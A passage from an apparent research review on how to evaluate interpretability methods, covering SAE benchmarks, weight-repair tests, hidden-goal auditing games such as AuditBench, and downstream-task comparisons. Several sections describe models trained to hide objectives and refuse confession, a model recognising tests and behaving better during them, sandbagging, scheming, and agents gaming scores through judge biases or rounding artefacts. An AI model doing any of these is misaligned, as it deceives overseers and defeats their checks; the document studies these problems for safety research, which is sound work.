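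Planted features can also test other evaluators. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs on the synthetic activations and checked whether scores used on real language models tracked how well each SAE had recovered the planted features. One of these scores measures how much of a bias disappears when researchers switch off the SAE features most associated with it. With many SAE features switched off, SAEs that had recovered the planted features better tended to score worse.

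A second score tests whether switching off the features for one concept leaves related concepts alone. It failed on a real language model, where it fell as the SAEs trained for longer when many features were switched off. Chanin recommends dropping both scores. But two of the others he examined can't be checked against planted features, because one requires features that can be described in words and the other requires a real language model to intervene on.

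### Damaged networks

Researchers can also break an ordinarily trained network. They plant only the damage, so they don't need to know how the rest of the network works.

In *Bench the Weights* (late November 2026), Faro, Lopardo and colleagues tested whether agents can debug such networks. They took 42 public pretrained networks from seven domains, the largest with 230 million parameters, and had one agent put two or three bugs into each. The bugs change at most 3% of a network's weights. An exact repair always exists, but the damage is hard to notice and simple workarounds don't fix it. A second agent gets the modified network, 25 minutes, and 50 forward passes on a CPU. It can't use gradients, which rules out ordinary retraining, and nobody tells it that the network was changed.

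The score is the share of lost performance that the agent recovers on hidden test data:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{repaired} - \text{damaged}}{\text{original} - \text{damaged}}$$

If the bugs cut a network's accuracy from 80% to 40% and the agent brings it back to 70%, the agent has recovered 75% of the lost accuracy, which is the threshold for counting a problem as solved.

Faro and colleagues tested 19 frontier models. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, recovered 80% of the lost performance on average and solved 30 to 31 of the 42 problems. Most models recovered between 10% and 38%. Gemini 4 Neon recovered 25% under the normal 25-minute limit and 83% with two hours. A low score at 25 minutes may therefore reflect an agent's speed more than what it can work out, but a longer limit would leave the best agents little room to improve. Scores have also risen quickly with new model releases.

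Agents usually located the bugs, but they often undid correct edits that had not yet improved the score. This could happen when one bug scrambles an early layer and another scrambles a late one. Repairing the early layer may not measurably improve the score, because the late layer still scrambles its input. Hill-climbing, which keeps only the edits that raise the score, would then discard a correct repair. An agent that understood what the early layer was supposed to do would have a reason to keep the edit.

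Bench the Weights measures recovered performance and not a stated explanation, so it doesn't score that understanding directly. *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) required both. Agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 were given vision models, some healthy and others with faults such as flipped filters or rotated input images. The agents had to say whether anything was wrong, diagnose the fault and edit the weights to fix it.

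The agents repaired 123 of 162 faulty models and left all 21 healthy ones alone. They repaired the model in 115 of the 124 runs with a correct diagnosis and in none of the 13 with a wrong one. A repair was therefore a good sign of a correct diagnosis in this setting, although only the AI assistant that had run the experiments judged the diagnoses.

Li and colleagues also checked how much of this needed an agent. After seeing the fault types and the agents' solutions, they wrote an ordinary script that repaired 30 of 48 faulty models, compared with 33 for the agents. On five new types of fault, the agents repaired all 15 models and the script repaired 4. An evaluator that keeps reusing the same types of fault may therefore measure something that a script can do.

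Two other experiments give more reason for caution about recovery scores. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a model with 27 billion parameters repaired a copy of itself in which eight rows of one matrix had been overwritten with large random values. It found the right matrix, but none of the 139,264 damaged weights returned to its original value, and the repaired rows were no more similar to the originals than random values were. The repair mainly made the damaged rows about 20 times smaller, which reduced the harm they did. A model can evidently recover without anyone learning what the lost weights did.

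In *Weight Space Programming for Vision Language Model Repair* (2026), an agent found the damage from traces of how the researchers had made it. The original weights were stored at low precision, but the researchers had computed the faults at higher precision, so only the changed weights had extra digits. The agent used these digits to locate the damage and usually restored rescaled weights exactly, but it repaired neither of the two models unaided when the digits were removed. Rounding the damaged weights removes this clue, and the paper recommends that studies of weight repair include such a control. Without one, an agent that hill-climbs on an evaluator could improve its score by detecting rounding errors, without learning anything about neural networks.

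### Models with a hidden goal

Model organisms are models that researchers train to have a known flaw, so that others can test methods for finding it. Of the planted testbeds, they most closely match a central worry in AI safety, that a model might have goals its developers don't know about.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in the system that rated its answers, and to conceal that objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three found it, using SAEs, attacks on the model's behaviour and searches of its training data.

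A game like this is hard to repeat because auditors who have learned the answer can't play again. Later in 2025, Bricken and colleagues replaced the human teams with agents, which can start afresh each time, but still used the same model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to 56 models with 14 behaviours between them. One model flatters its users, another subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests, and another gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback.

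Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways. They trained some models on chat transcripts in which the assistant showed the behaviour, and others on 40,000 made-up documents reporting that the model behaved that way. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which gave 56 models in total (14 × 2 × 2).

The automated auditor ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model it was auditing and, in most conditions, use one other tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a judge model counted the run as a success if any was right. With chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

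The tools that helped most did not look inside the model:

| Tool, with a helper model writing the prompts | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion: the model continues plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling: the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling: the auditor chooses the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |

Without the helper model, the auditor had to write its own prompts for the same three tools, and it did no better than with chat alone.

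Tools that read or changed activations raised the auditor's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents with the weaker concealment method. One of these models was sceptical of AI regulation. The auditor identified this scepticism in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and 8 of 16 with an SAE, but in 15 of 16 with each of two text-based tools. On models with stronger concealment training, the tools that used activations made the auditor slightly worse on average.

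Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the auditor. When the auditor had to write its own prompts for the text-completion tool, it never used the tool in two-thirds of runs. Steering a model towards honesty made it admit to misalignment it didn't have, which sent the auditor after false leads. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE showed features related to the format of programming problems, but the auditor asked generic coding questions instead of looking for cheating.

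AuditBench therefore tests the tools and the auditor together. A stronger auditor might use an SAE's output better and change the ranking of the tools, so results from one auditor may soon be outdated.

The scoring rule also doesn't penalize wrong guesses, which is a weakness when testing agents trained after the benchmark was published. An agent that remembered the list of 14 behaviours could name the same ten for every model and be right for 71% of them, which beats the best tool. Claude Haiku 4.5 is older than the benchmark and could not have done this. Later tests will need new behaviours or a penalty for wrong guesses.

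### Do the rankings transfer to natural models?

The main objection to all these testbeds is that planted mechanisms may differ from learned ones, so the method that does best on a testbed may not do best on a natural model. Google DeepMind's interpretability team holds work on toy models, very small language models and model organisms to a higher standard because it thinks these settings are so artificial that researchers can easily end up studying quirks that won't generalise. The team expects a project that uses one to have a convincing real-world goal and a task that tracks progress towards it. It still accepts some tasks with planted answers, and gives the hidden-goal game as an example of one that really is about understanding a model.

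There is good evidence that model organisms can be unrealistically easy. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 of them with the models they were made from. The differences in activations revealed what the training was about, even on unrelated text, and an agent that used them did much better than agents limited to inputs and outputs. Ordinary chat training covers many subjects at once and should leave weaker, more scattered traces. The paper suggests mixing as much unrelated data into the training as possible without losing the planted behaviour.

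The text-based tools won on AuditBench, even though such traces might be expected to favour interpretability tools. This makes their win harder to dismiss as a product of the planting, with two caveats. First, none of AuditBench's tools compared a model with its earlier version, which is the comparison that exposed the traces. Second, the text-based tools had their own advantage. Text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs on models trained on documents with the weaker concealment method, and these models had learned their behaviour from the sort of text that the tool makes them produce. On models trained on transcripts with the stronger method, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

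The usual defence of planted cases is that they are a minimum test. If a method can't find a known circuit in a tiny network, it probably won't find an unknown one in a large model. Lindner and colleagues, Gupta and colleagues, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso all defend their testbeds roughly this way. Planted cases also take little compute, so researchers can use them to try immature ideas that don't yet justify a compute-heavy experiment on a language model.

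This defence works only if the planted case is easier in every way that matters to the method. Tracr's clean, mostly empty networks plausibly meet that condition. It is less clear that InterpBench's do, because their small gradients may make a circuit harder for some methods to find than it would be in a natural network. A minimum bar is also of limited use to an agent that is hill-climbing, because it can rule out bad methods but doesn't rank the ones that pass.

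Few studies compare planted and natural cases directly, and their results are mixed. Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC on compiled networks, networks with a trained-in circuit and naturally trained networks, using the same 11 tasks. When they removed the components that ACDC had rejected, the networks with a trained-in circuit behaved more like the natural ones than the compiled networks did. This is encouraging, but the comparison used only one method, so it doesn't show whether several methods would rank in the same order on planted and natural networks.

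*MIB* (2025), a benchmark that scores circuits by how faithfully they represent a model's behaviour, found that attribution and mask-optimisation methods did best. On InterpBench, basic attribution patching did poorly, and subnetwork probing, which optimises a mask, did worse than ACDC. The benchmarks use different tasks, scoring rules and versions of the methods, so the results don't clearly contradict each other, but they give some reason to doubt that InterpBench's ranking would hold elsewhere.

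The evidence for transfer to language models is better for SAEs. On SynthSAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs learned the best features but had poor overall reconstruction. These SAEs are also trained to reconstruct the activations from small subsets of their features. Matching pursuit SAEs showed the opposite pattern. Researchers had already seen similar results on language models, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that the pattern held when they changed how common, correlated and variable the planted features were.

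However, these are large differences between designs, and an agent mostly makes small improvements to one design. For small differences, there is hardly a natural ranking to compare with. When Chanin compared four very different SAEs on a language model, the standard scores ranked them in broadly similar orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.44. For four close variants of one design, the correlation was 0.08, so the rankings were almost unrelated.

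Testbeds can favor different designs even when both have planted features. In the synthetic tests by Korznikov and colleagues, Matryoshka SAEs were among the designs that recovered almost none of the features, while a simpler design called TopK recovered nearly all of them in one setting. Those tests used only 100 dimensions, compared with 768 in SynthSAEBench. Their results would have given an agent good reason to abandon Matryoshka SAEs, which it would have built on if it had used SynthSAEBench instead.

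## Downstream tasks as the measure of a method

When testbeds give conflicting results about which SAE design is best, researchers can also compare the designs on downstream tasks, which can be scored without knowing the ground truth about a model's internals. The task should make sense to someone who has never heard of interpretability. Flagging requests for help with a crime would qualify, but finding a model's "true concepts" would not.

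A result on such a task means little without a baseline. Suppose a classifier built from SAE features catches 95% of harmful requests. If a second language model catches 97% by reading the requests alone, there was no need to look inside the first model. If the second model catches only 90%, but a simple linear probe on the first model's activations catches 99%, looking inside was worthwhile, but there was no need for the SAE. An evaluator therefore needs both a black-box baseline and the simplest method that uses a model's internals. For steering, a meaningless intervention is also a useful comparison. Tan and colleagues also steered with a random direction, and counted only the part of a feature's effect that exceeded the random direction's.

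Most of the jobs that matter for safety involve future models, so researchers have to work on proxy tasks. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda calls the real goal a "North Star" and gives an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment on Anthropic's tests because it could often tell that it was being tested. Researchers took the difference between its activations on a prompt about being in a test and a prompt about talking to a real user. When they subtracted this difference from the model's activations, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases. The North Star is to make future models behave during tests as they would outside them, and the proxy task is to do this with Sonnet 4.5.

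Success on a good proxy task should make people more confident of reaching the North Star goal. A lie detector that only catches models when they write "I should lie now" could get a perfect score today and still miss a model that deceives people without saying so.

### Rewarding methods that help with unseen tasks

A 2025 proposal for automating interpretability research turns this idea into a reward for agents. A research agent develops an interpretability method $I$ for a target model $M$, and a separate execution agent uses the method to do tasks. The reward is

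$$R = E_{t \sim T}\left[R_t\left(E_{x \sim t}\left[I(x, t, v_{I,M})\right]\right)\right]$$

Here $t$ is a task from the collection $T$, $x$ is one case within that task, and $v_{I,M}$ is an analysis of the model that the method produces before anyone gives it a task. $R_t$ scores the method's output on one task, and $R$ is the average over tasks. Each round has five steps:

1. The research agent writes a method, using a set of practice tasks as a guide.
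2. The evaluator runs the method once on the target model and stores the resulting analysis. If the method were an SAE, this step would be training the SAE.
3. The execution agent does each held-out task without the method, while the evaluator records its performance and the computing it used.
4. The execution agent does the same tasks again with the method and the stored analysis.
5. The evaluator rewards better performance and saved computing, averages over the held-out tasks, and uses the result to train the research agent.

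The reward takes compute into account because the execution agent could do most of the tasks without the method if it had enough time. The evaluator doesn't count the compute used to produce the stored analysis, since one analysis serves every task.

Suppose a percentage point of accuracy is worth 1 and a saved GPU-hour is worth 0.5. With invented numbers, a method might do this on two held-out tasks:

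| Task | Accuracy without → with the method | GPU-hours without → with the method | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a model's test score under the best possible prompt | 80% → 78% | 40 → 10 | −2 + 15 = 13 |
| Choose the most useful training examples | 60% → 70% | 20 → 24 | 10 − 2 = 8 |

The average reward is 10.5. The method slightly reduced accuracy on the first task but made it much faster, and it improved accuracy on the second but made it slightly slower.

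Suppose a rival method adds 4 points of accuracy on the first task and 12 on the second but saves no GPU-hours. Its reward is 8, so it loses to the first method. But if a saved GPU-hour is worth only 0.1, the first method's reward falls to 5.3 and the rival wins. The weight on saved GPU-hours therefore determines which method the research agent will build on. The proposal's author acknowledges that the trade-off might work only after precise tuning, and that the tuning might take too many resources.

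Held-out tasks are meant to stop the research agent from building a separate trick for each task. A probe for harmful requests, for example, wouldn't help choose training examples. To score well, the agent has to find something about the model that is useful for tasks it hasn't seen, much as a scientific theory has to predict new kinds of observations. Some probes could still earn a reward, such as one that reads how confident the model is, which might help with many tasks. That seems fair, because whoever thought to look for confidence has found something general about the model.

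This set-up has two weaknesses. The research agent learns from its scores on the held-out tasks, which creates the leaderboard problem that Blum and Hardt described, so the final test needs a third set of tasks. Also, because the analysis is not penalised, a method could run the model on millions of prompts and store the replies, and the execution agent could then look up answers in this very large table of behaviour. Penalising the length of the stored analysis would make this less attractive.

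### Which tasks are suitable

The proposal sets three conditions for a task. It must take a lot of work to find the answer from the model's behaviour, it must take little work to check an answer, and knowledge of the model's internals must be able to help, at least in principle. The tasks don't have to be about safety.

One of its suggested tasks is to determine how much each worked example in a prompt contributes to the model's success. The standard measure, the Shapley value, averages the effect of adding an example to every possible subset of the others. With ten examples there are 1,024 subsets to run, so the behavioural approach takes a lot of compute. Other suggested tasks are to predict whether a jailbreak will work on new requests, and to find the point in an answer where the model's confidence in its conclusion reaches 90%.

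Checking a method takes little compute only after somebody has computed the right answer. For the ten-example prompt, they have to run all 1,024 subsets, but only once. They can then use the stored result to score any number of methods.

The author guesses that about 25 tasks would be enough for practice, for choosing between methods and for a final test. On this view, nobody has to confirm in advance that every task meets all three conditions. The evaluator can drop tasks whose answers it can't check. Tasks that are easy to predict from behaviour, or that the model's internals can't help with, only slow down learning.

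This seems too optimistic. If the 25 tasks are split evenly, each set has about eight, and if half of those are unsuitable, the reward depends on four. Besides adding noise, an unsuitable task can mislead the agent. If a black-box shortcut works better than anything that uses internals, the reward will lead the agent towards the shortcut. Whether internals can help is also the hardest condition to check, because nobody knows until some method succeeds.

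The proposal excludes tasks on which a language model judges the answers, because an agent that optimised against a judge would learn the judge's biases instead of how the target model works. Gao and colleagues measured the same effect when they optimised text against an imitation of the true score. Excluding these tasks loses some of the ones that matter most. Safety researchers would like to find situations in which a model would behave badly, but recognising bad behaviour generally takes a judge. The author suggests that a method trained on other tasks could still search for such situations, as long as nobody optimises it too hard against the judge.

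### How sparse autoencoders did

Research on SAEs is the best test so far of judging methods by downstream tasks. For years, researchers mostly tried to improve how accurately an SAE could reconstruct activations with a given number of active features. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an SAE with unlimited features could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active feature at a time and still explain nothing. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent the first half of 2024 on such measures, and Nanda doesn't think the team learned much from them.

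In early 2025, several groups compared SAEs with simple baselines. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) tested two tasks on two Gemma models: detecting whether a text contains a concept, and steering a model to write about it. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers.

For detection, the score is AUROC, so guessing would average 0.5. For steering, a judge model gives each reply 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

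$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{\text{concept}} + \frac{1}{\text{instruction}} + \frac{1}{\text{fluency}}}$$

A reply with marks of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. A fluent reply that is all about the concept but ignores the instruction scores 0.

| Method | Detection (0–1) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | – | 0.615 |
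| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen using labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

Difference in means is a very simple method that takes the average activation on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it. It beat the SAE on both tasks. Even counting words detected concepts much better than an SAE feature chosen by its label.

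Much of the failure at detection came from the features' labels, which a language model had written and which were often shallow. When Wu and colleagues used labelled texts to pick the feature instead, detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917. The SAEs often contained a feature that tracked the concept, but the concept's label was on a different feature. Choosing features that were better detectors did not improve steering, however. Similarly, the linear probe was among the best methods at detection but worse than the SAE at steering. An agent could therefore improve detection scores without making any progress on steering.

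The best detectors used activations and did slightly better than prompting, so looking inside a model can still be useful. For steering, however, none of the methods that worked on activations came close to prompting on the larger model.

SAEs could still have an advantage in detection when data are poor, because a classifier that uses a few meaningful features might be less likely to learn irrelevant patterns. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 datasets, with questions such as whether a headline made the front page. To see what researchers would gain by adding SAE probes to five ordinary methods, they picked the method that did best on each dataset's validation data and then measured it on separate test data. This kept SAEs from looking good just because someone had tried many of them and reported the best test result.

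With plenty of balanced data, this procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues also found no meaningful average improvement with few training examples, rare classes or randomly flipped labels. On eight datasets where the test texts differed from the training texts, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. One such probe, which had learned to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences, used eight features, including one about scientific equipment. Using only the most relevant feature improved its results on the altered texts. Reading the features helped to find the fault, but the fault was in the SAE probe itself.

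*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that early results repeatedly favoured SAEs, but the advantage disappeared once the researchers looked harder for a strong baseline. An agent whose reward is the gap between its method and a baseline has no reason to look for a stronger one, so people or a separate agent would have to keep improving the baseline.

### Google DeepMind's test

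Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind, ran a similar test on a problem more relevant to safety. They trained classifiers to detect whether a user wanted to do harm, even when the request contained a jailbreak. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The hardest test set used datasets, jailbreaks and disguises that the classifiers had not seen in training.

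A linear probe on the activations reached an AUROC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests. Probes using a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data well. Probes using about 20 features could, and did well on new examples of the same kind, but they were clearly worse than the activation probe on the unfamiliar requests. Smith and colleagues had expected the SAE probes to do better there. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

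The SAEs had also lost relevant information. A linear probe trained on SAE reconstructions instead of the original activations scored no more than about 0.002 lower on familiar requests, but 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar ones. An evaluator that tested only familiar requests would have missed almost all of this loss.

The team decided to make SAE research a lower priority. This one experiment would not have been enough to justify that, but other groups had found similar results for probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. The team argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not have been so hard to find convincing tasks on which they beat other methods. A few months of downstream comparisons led the team to change its plans, which much longer work on reconstruction had not done.

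It is less clear what we can conclude from the failures about SAEs in general. Some researchers objected that there had never been a strong reason to expect interpretability to help with detecting harmful intent. Smith and colleagues were no longer sure that even a perfect SAE should beat a linear probe on this task. "Harmful intent" might be a mixture of many concepts. The SAE might have failed to learn the right ones, or it might have learned misleading patterns just as well as useful ones. An agent couldn't tell from a low score which of these explanations applied, so it wouldn't know whether to improve the SAE or give up on it.

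SAEs did help the researchers find a flaw in their data, though the scores don't reflect this. While comparing the harmful and harmless requests, they noticed that a feature for question marks separated the two very well, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. They fixed the data, which probably improved the linear probe too, so the final comparison understates what the SAE contributed. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws by looking at the texts on which an ordinary probe responded most strongly, so SAEs may not be necessary even for finding flaws in data.

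Nanda concludes that SAEs are useful for generating unexpected hypotheses but do worse than probes and steering vectors when researchers already know which concept they want. This is a problem for evaluators because most downstream tasks specify the concept in advance. Audits for hidden goals are among the few scored tasks that don't.

These experiments also suggest how SAEs would do under the 2025 proposal. SAEs are the kind of analysis the proposal is meant for, since researchers can train one once and then use it for many tasks, and the proposal wouldn't count that training against the method. But the result would depend on what the execution agent is allowed to do without the method. SAEs might look valuable on some tasks if the agent can use only inputs and outputs, but most of that advantage would probably disappear if it can also train a linear probe, which takes very little computing.

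### Comparing SAEs with one another

Agents that hill-climb on SAEs would probably use SAEBench to compare versions. Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs and scored them on eight measures, some of which are downstream tasks. One task is to remove a model's knowledge of dangerous biology while keeping its other knowledge. Another is to change one fact without changing related ones, for example so that a model answers that Paris is in Japan but still answers that Parisians speak French.

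SAEs that reconstructed activations better did not reliably score better on these measures. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations slightly worse than several other designs but, in the usual range of sparsity, scored best on five of the eight measures.

Baselines without SAEs do better than SAEs on several of SAEBench's tasks. The benchmark keeps these tasks because they cover different aspects of SAE quality. An agent could therefore raise an SAE's score many times and still have a method that nobody should use for those tasks. Karvonen and colleagues advise against combining the measures into one number, since any choice of weights would be arbitrary. But an agent needs some rule for deciding which version to keep, so someone would have to choose the weights anyway.

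Small improvements are also hard to detect. Chanin ran the tests five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. On one of the two tests he recommends dropping, the average score was 0.094 with 50 features switched off, and two SAEs would have to differ by 0.083 for a single run of each to show a reliable difference. For a test based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets, the required difference was only 0.004 when the probes used a single feature. It was 0.035 for the older version of that test, which used five datasets.

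Close variants of one design were hard to separate even with the 113-dataset test. Chanin trained four such variants in three rounds, and on several of SAEBench's tests a different variant scored best in each round. An agent that trained each variant once would often have kept the wrong one. Encouragingly, though, the most reliable test came from a study in which SAEs lost. Smith and colleagues likewise note that failed applications can become tests for later methods.

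### Later results on steering

SAEs may be better for steering than the early results suggested. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) suspected that the problem was poor labels. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each SAE feature, they measured how often it was active in each post and looked for the tag that matched best. They kept the 50 best matches.

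Steering with these features came close to the LoRA score from AxBench on several forums, and the method also worked on a layer not used for tuning. Prompting was still better, but its lead over SAEs mostly disappeared when replies were judged only on whether they included the concept.

This was an easier test than AxBench in one respect. AxBench starts with a concept and tests whether a method can steer towards it, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen started with the features that best matched a tag. Their results don't help someone who wants to steer towards a topic those features don't cover. Prompting also did better with the new labels than with the old ones, which suggests that the topics were simpler. The results show that some SAE features steer well, but not that an SAE will have a good feature for any concept a user needs.

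Jørgensen and Hansen also found that the judge model gave some replies a 0 for topic inclusion even though they matched the requested topic. An agent could learn to exploit such errors, which is why the 2025 proposal would not allow AxBench's steering score as a target.

Steering tests also need a lot of computing, so researchers might hope to use a measure of interpretability that needs less. To test whether this would work, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025, *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*) trained 90 SAEs on three language models. They scored each SAE's interpretability by having a language model describe its features and then predict when they would be active. They measured steering as AxBench does.

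The two scores agreed only weakly, with a Kendall rank correlation of 0.298. This measure is the share of pairs on which two rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree. If we ignore ties, the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better at steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by guessing. The correlation was 0.54 for SAEs with about 50 active features, 0.18 for those with 160, and slightly negative for those with 520, though the negative value could be due to chance.

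Wang and colleagues then looked for features that steer better. They strengthened one feature at a time and measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next words. Using features with large effects raised the steering score on Gemma-2-2B from 0.133 to 0.328. Some of this gain may be luck, because they tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the best.

More interpretable SAEs did not gain more from this selection (correlation −0.07, 95% confidence interval −0.20 to 0.07). Wang and colleagues' conclusion that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the features that steer best goes further than this evidence. They measured each SAE's percentage improvement over its own starting score, and an SAE that starts with a low score has more room to improve. The more interpretable SAEs could still have been better at steering after selection.

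Even so, a correlation of 0.3 is too low for an agent to use interpretability scores in place of a steering test. The agent could use the scores to discard some poor designs, but it would often discard good ones too.

### Does usefulness show understanding?

The evidence so far gives reasons to doubt that a method which helps with a downstream task has revealed something about the model, though judging methods by these tasks assumes it has. ReFT-r1 steers much better than an SAE, but it trains a new direction for each concept, which teaches researchers little about the model. The vector that changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour was useful, although it came from a single pair of prompts and explained little about how the model recognises tests. Conversely, the question-mark feature revealed something true that didn't show up in any score.

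The 2025 proposal tries to strengthen the link by using many tasks that the research agent hasn't seen. A method that helps with jobs as different as predicting jailbreaks and choosing training examples is more likely to have found something general. But its author doesn't think this would guarantee understanding. The proposal lists five places where progress might stall for a year, after agents equal to human experts have found methods far better than ours:

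| Outcome | Credence |
|---|---|
| A full translation of the network into a form that people can read, with concepts that match ours | 5% |
| General features or circuits that account for much of the model's performance | 35% |
| A collection of separate tools for different tasks, with no systematic account of the model | 25% |
| Black-box methods that beat interpretability on every task | 15% |
| Something else | 20% |

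By the author's estimate, a high reward is about as likely to come without a systematic account of the model as with one. The separate tools and the black-box methods, which wouldn't give such an account, have a combined credence of 40%, the same as the two outcomes that would. These credences are one person's guesses about methods that don't exist yet, but they come from someone who is optimistic about the approach.

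The author suggests that a penalty on the length of the stored analysis might prevent both bad outcomes. This could work for the separate tools, because a long list of them would take more space than one general account. It is less convincing for black-box methods, which may need no stored analysis, so the penalty would not affect them. A better defence would be to add each successful black-box method to the baseline. The research agent would then get further reward only for finding something that works better.

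High rewards might be enough if we only wanted to do more tasks of the same kind, but for safety we also want to use the resulting methods on problems that nobody can score. Whether they work there depends on how similar those problems are to the training tasks. The proposal gives one case where the methods are expected to work and one where they aren't.

The hopeful case is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. A method that has learned to estimate how well a model would do under the best possible prompt has probably found the parts of the model that determine what it can do. Those parts should also help show whether a wrong answer was deliberate or an ordinary mistake.

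A method could do very well on 25 training tasks and still completely miss the long-term goal of a scheming model. If the goal plays out over ten times as much text as any of those tasks contained, training on them would not have optimized the method to find the parts of the model that represent the goal.

A long-term scheming task is hard to build under the proposal's own conditions, though adding one would be the obvious solution. Checking an answer with little effort requires already knowing whether the model is scheming, so researchers would probably have to train a model to scheme. That brings back the doubt about whether results on planted goals transfer to natural ones.

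## Grading explanations when no answer is known

Interpretability researchers mostly want to explain ordinary models, where nobody planted an answer, and most explanations don't help with a task that a script can check. That leaves four ways to grade an explanation automatically. An evaluator can compare it with one that human researchers have published, compare it with an expert's choice, have another model review the work behind it, or compute an intrinsic metric from only the explanation and the model it explains.

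### Matching a published account

People have already analysed a few circuits in detail, so an obvious test is whether an agent reaches the same conclusions. Haklay and colleagues collected six such analyses:

| Task | What the model has to do | Model | Components | Published groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Name the person who receives something | GPT-2 Small | 18 heads | 6 |
| IOI | The same | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
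| Greater-Than | Complete "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads, 4 MLP layers | 2 |
| Acronyms | Finish the acronym of "Chief Executive Officer" after "CE" | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Coloured objects | Give the colour of one object from a list | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Entity tracking | Name the object in a given box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

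Each group contains components that do the same job, such as the name mover heads in the IOI circuit.

The agent received the list of components and 20 example prompts, so it only had to work out what each part of a known circuit did. It studied one component at a time. In each round it read the latest results, wrote down several hypotheses and chose experiments to distinguish between them. It took 4.5 rounds on average. Claude then sorted the components into groups from the descriptions, without further experiments. The simpler one-shot system wrote its descriptions after reading a fixed batch of results from ten prompts.

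GPT-5 acted as the judge. For each component's description, it picked the published group that fitted best, and the score was the share of picks that were correct. Haklay and colleagues scored the descriptions of whole groups in the same way. They also compared the groupings directly, without a judge. For example, if researchers had sorted five heads into {A, B, C} and {D, E}, and the agent had sorted them into {A, B} and {C, D, E}, four of the five heads would be in matching groups, for a score of 80%. The agent had no consistent advantage over the one-shot system on any of the three scores.

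Choosing from a short list inflates these scores. In Greater-Than, the two published groups are all the attention heads and all the MLP layers, so sorting the components by type would give a perfect grouping. In entity tracking, 40 of the 64 heads are "value fetchers", which copy the right object to the end of the sentence. An agent that gave this description for every head would score about 63%.

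Besides recalling the IOI circuit, Claude could often guess at circuits it didn't remember. When asked about entity tracking, it answered that it didn't recognise the circuit but then proposed an algorithm much like the published one. Mistakes in an agent's answers don't rule out memorisation, since Claude could list the heads in the IOI circuit but still explained the circuit imperfectly. GPT-5 also remembered the circuit, though it got some of the head numbers wrong. A judge that remembers the circuit might match the agent's description of head 9.9 on the number alone, because the description includes it.

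The test with scrambled tool outputs roughly measures how much memory and guessing contribute to an agent's score, because any points the agent still earns must come from one or the other. An evaluator could report the score from this test next to every regular score. This score might underestimate the contribution of memory, though, because an agent that trusts the misleading results may abandon an answer it remembers.

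Errors in the answer key are harder to deal with. Haklay and colleagues checked the 40 value fetchers on 500 examples. They measured whether each head attended most to the correct object, how often it promoted a wrong one, and whether replacing its output made the correct answer more likely. Some heads did not behave as labeled, so their labels are doubtful, like that of the "previous-token head" in Pythia-160M. Random errors would only add noise, but an agent that hill-climbs on this score would also learn to repeat whatever mistakes the original researchers tended to make.

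Even a perfect answer key can't be used to grade a new finding. For example, the agent reported that head 9.9 works for people's names but not for companies. The published description doesn't cover this, so the agent would get the same mark whether the claim was true or false.

The score also doesn't measure how the agent reached its answer. The agent wrote new prompts to test its hypotheses, for example with different verbs or with both people acting, while the one-shot system couldn't test anything. Haklay and colleagues regard this as a real advantage that the score misses. On a new circuit, such experiments are the main reason to believe the explanation, though on a circuit whose answer is already published, one could reasonably call them wasted if they don't improve the answer.

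### Matching an expert's choice

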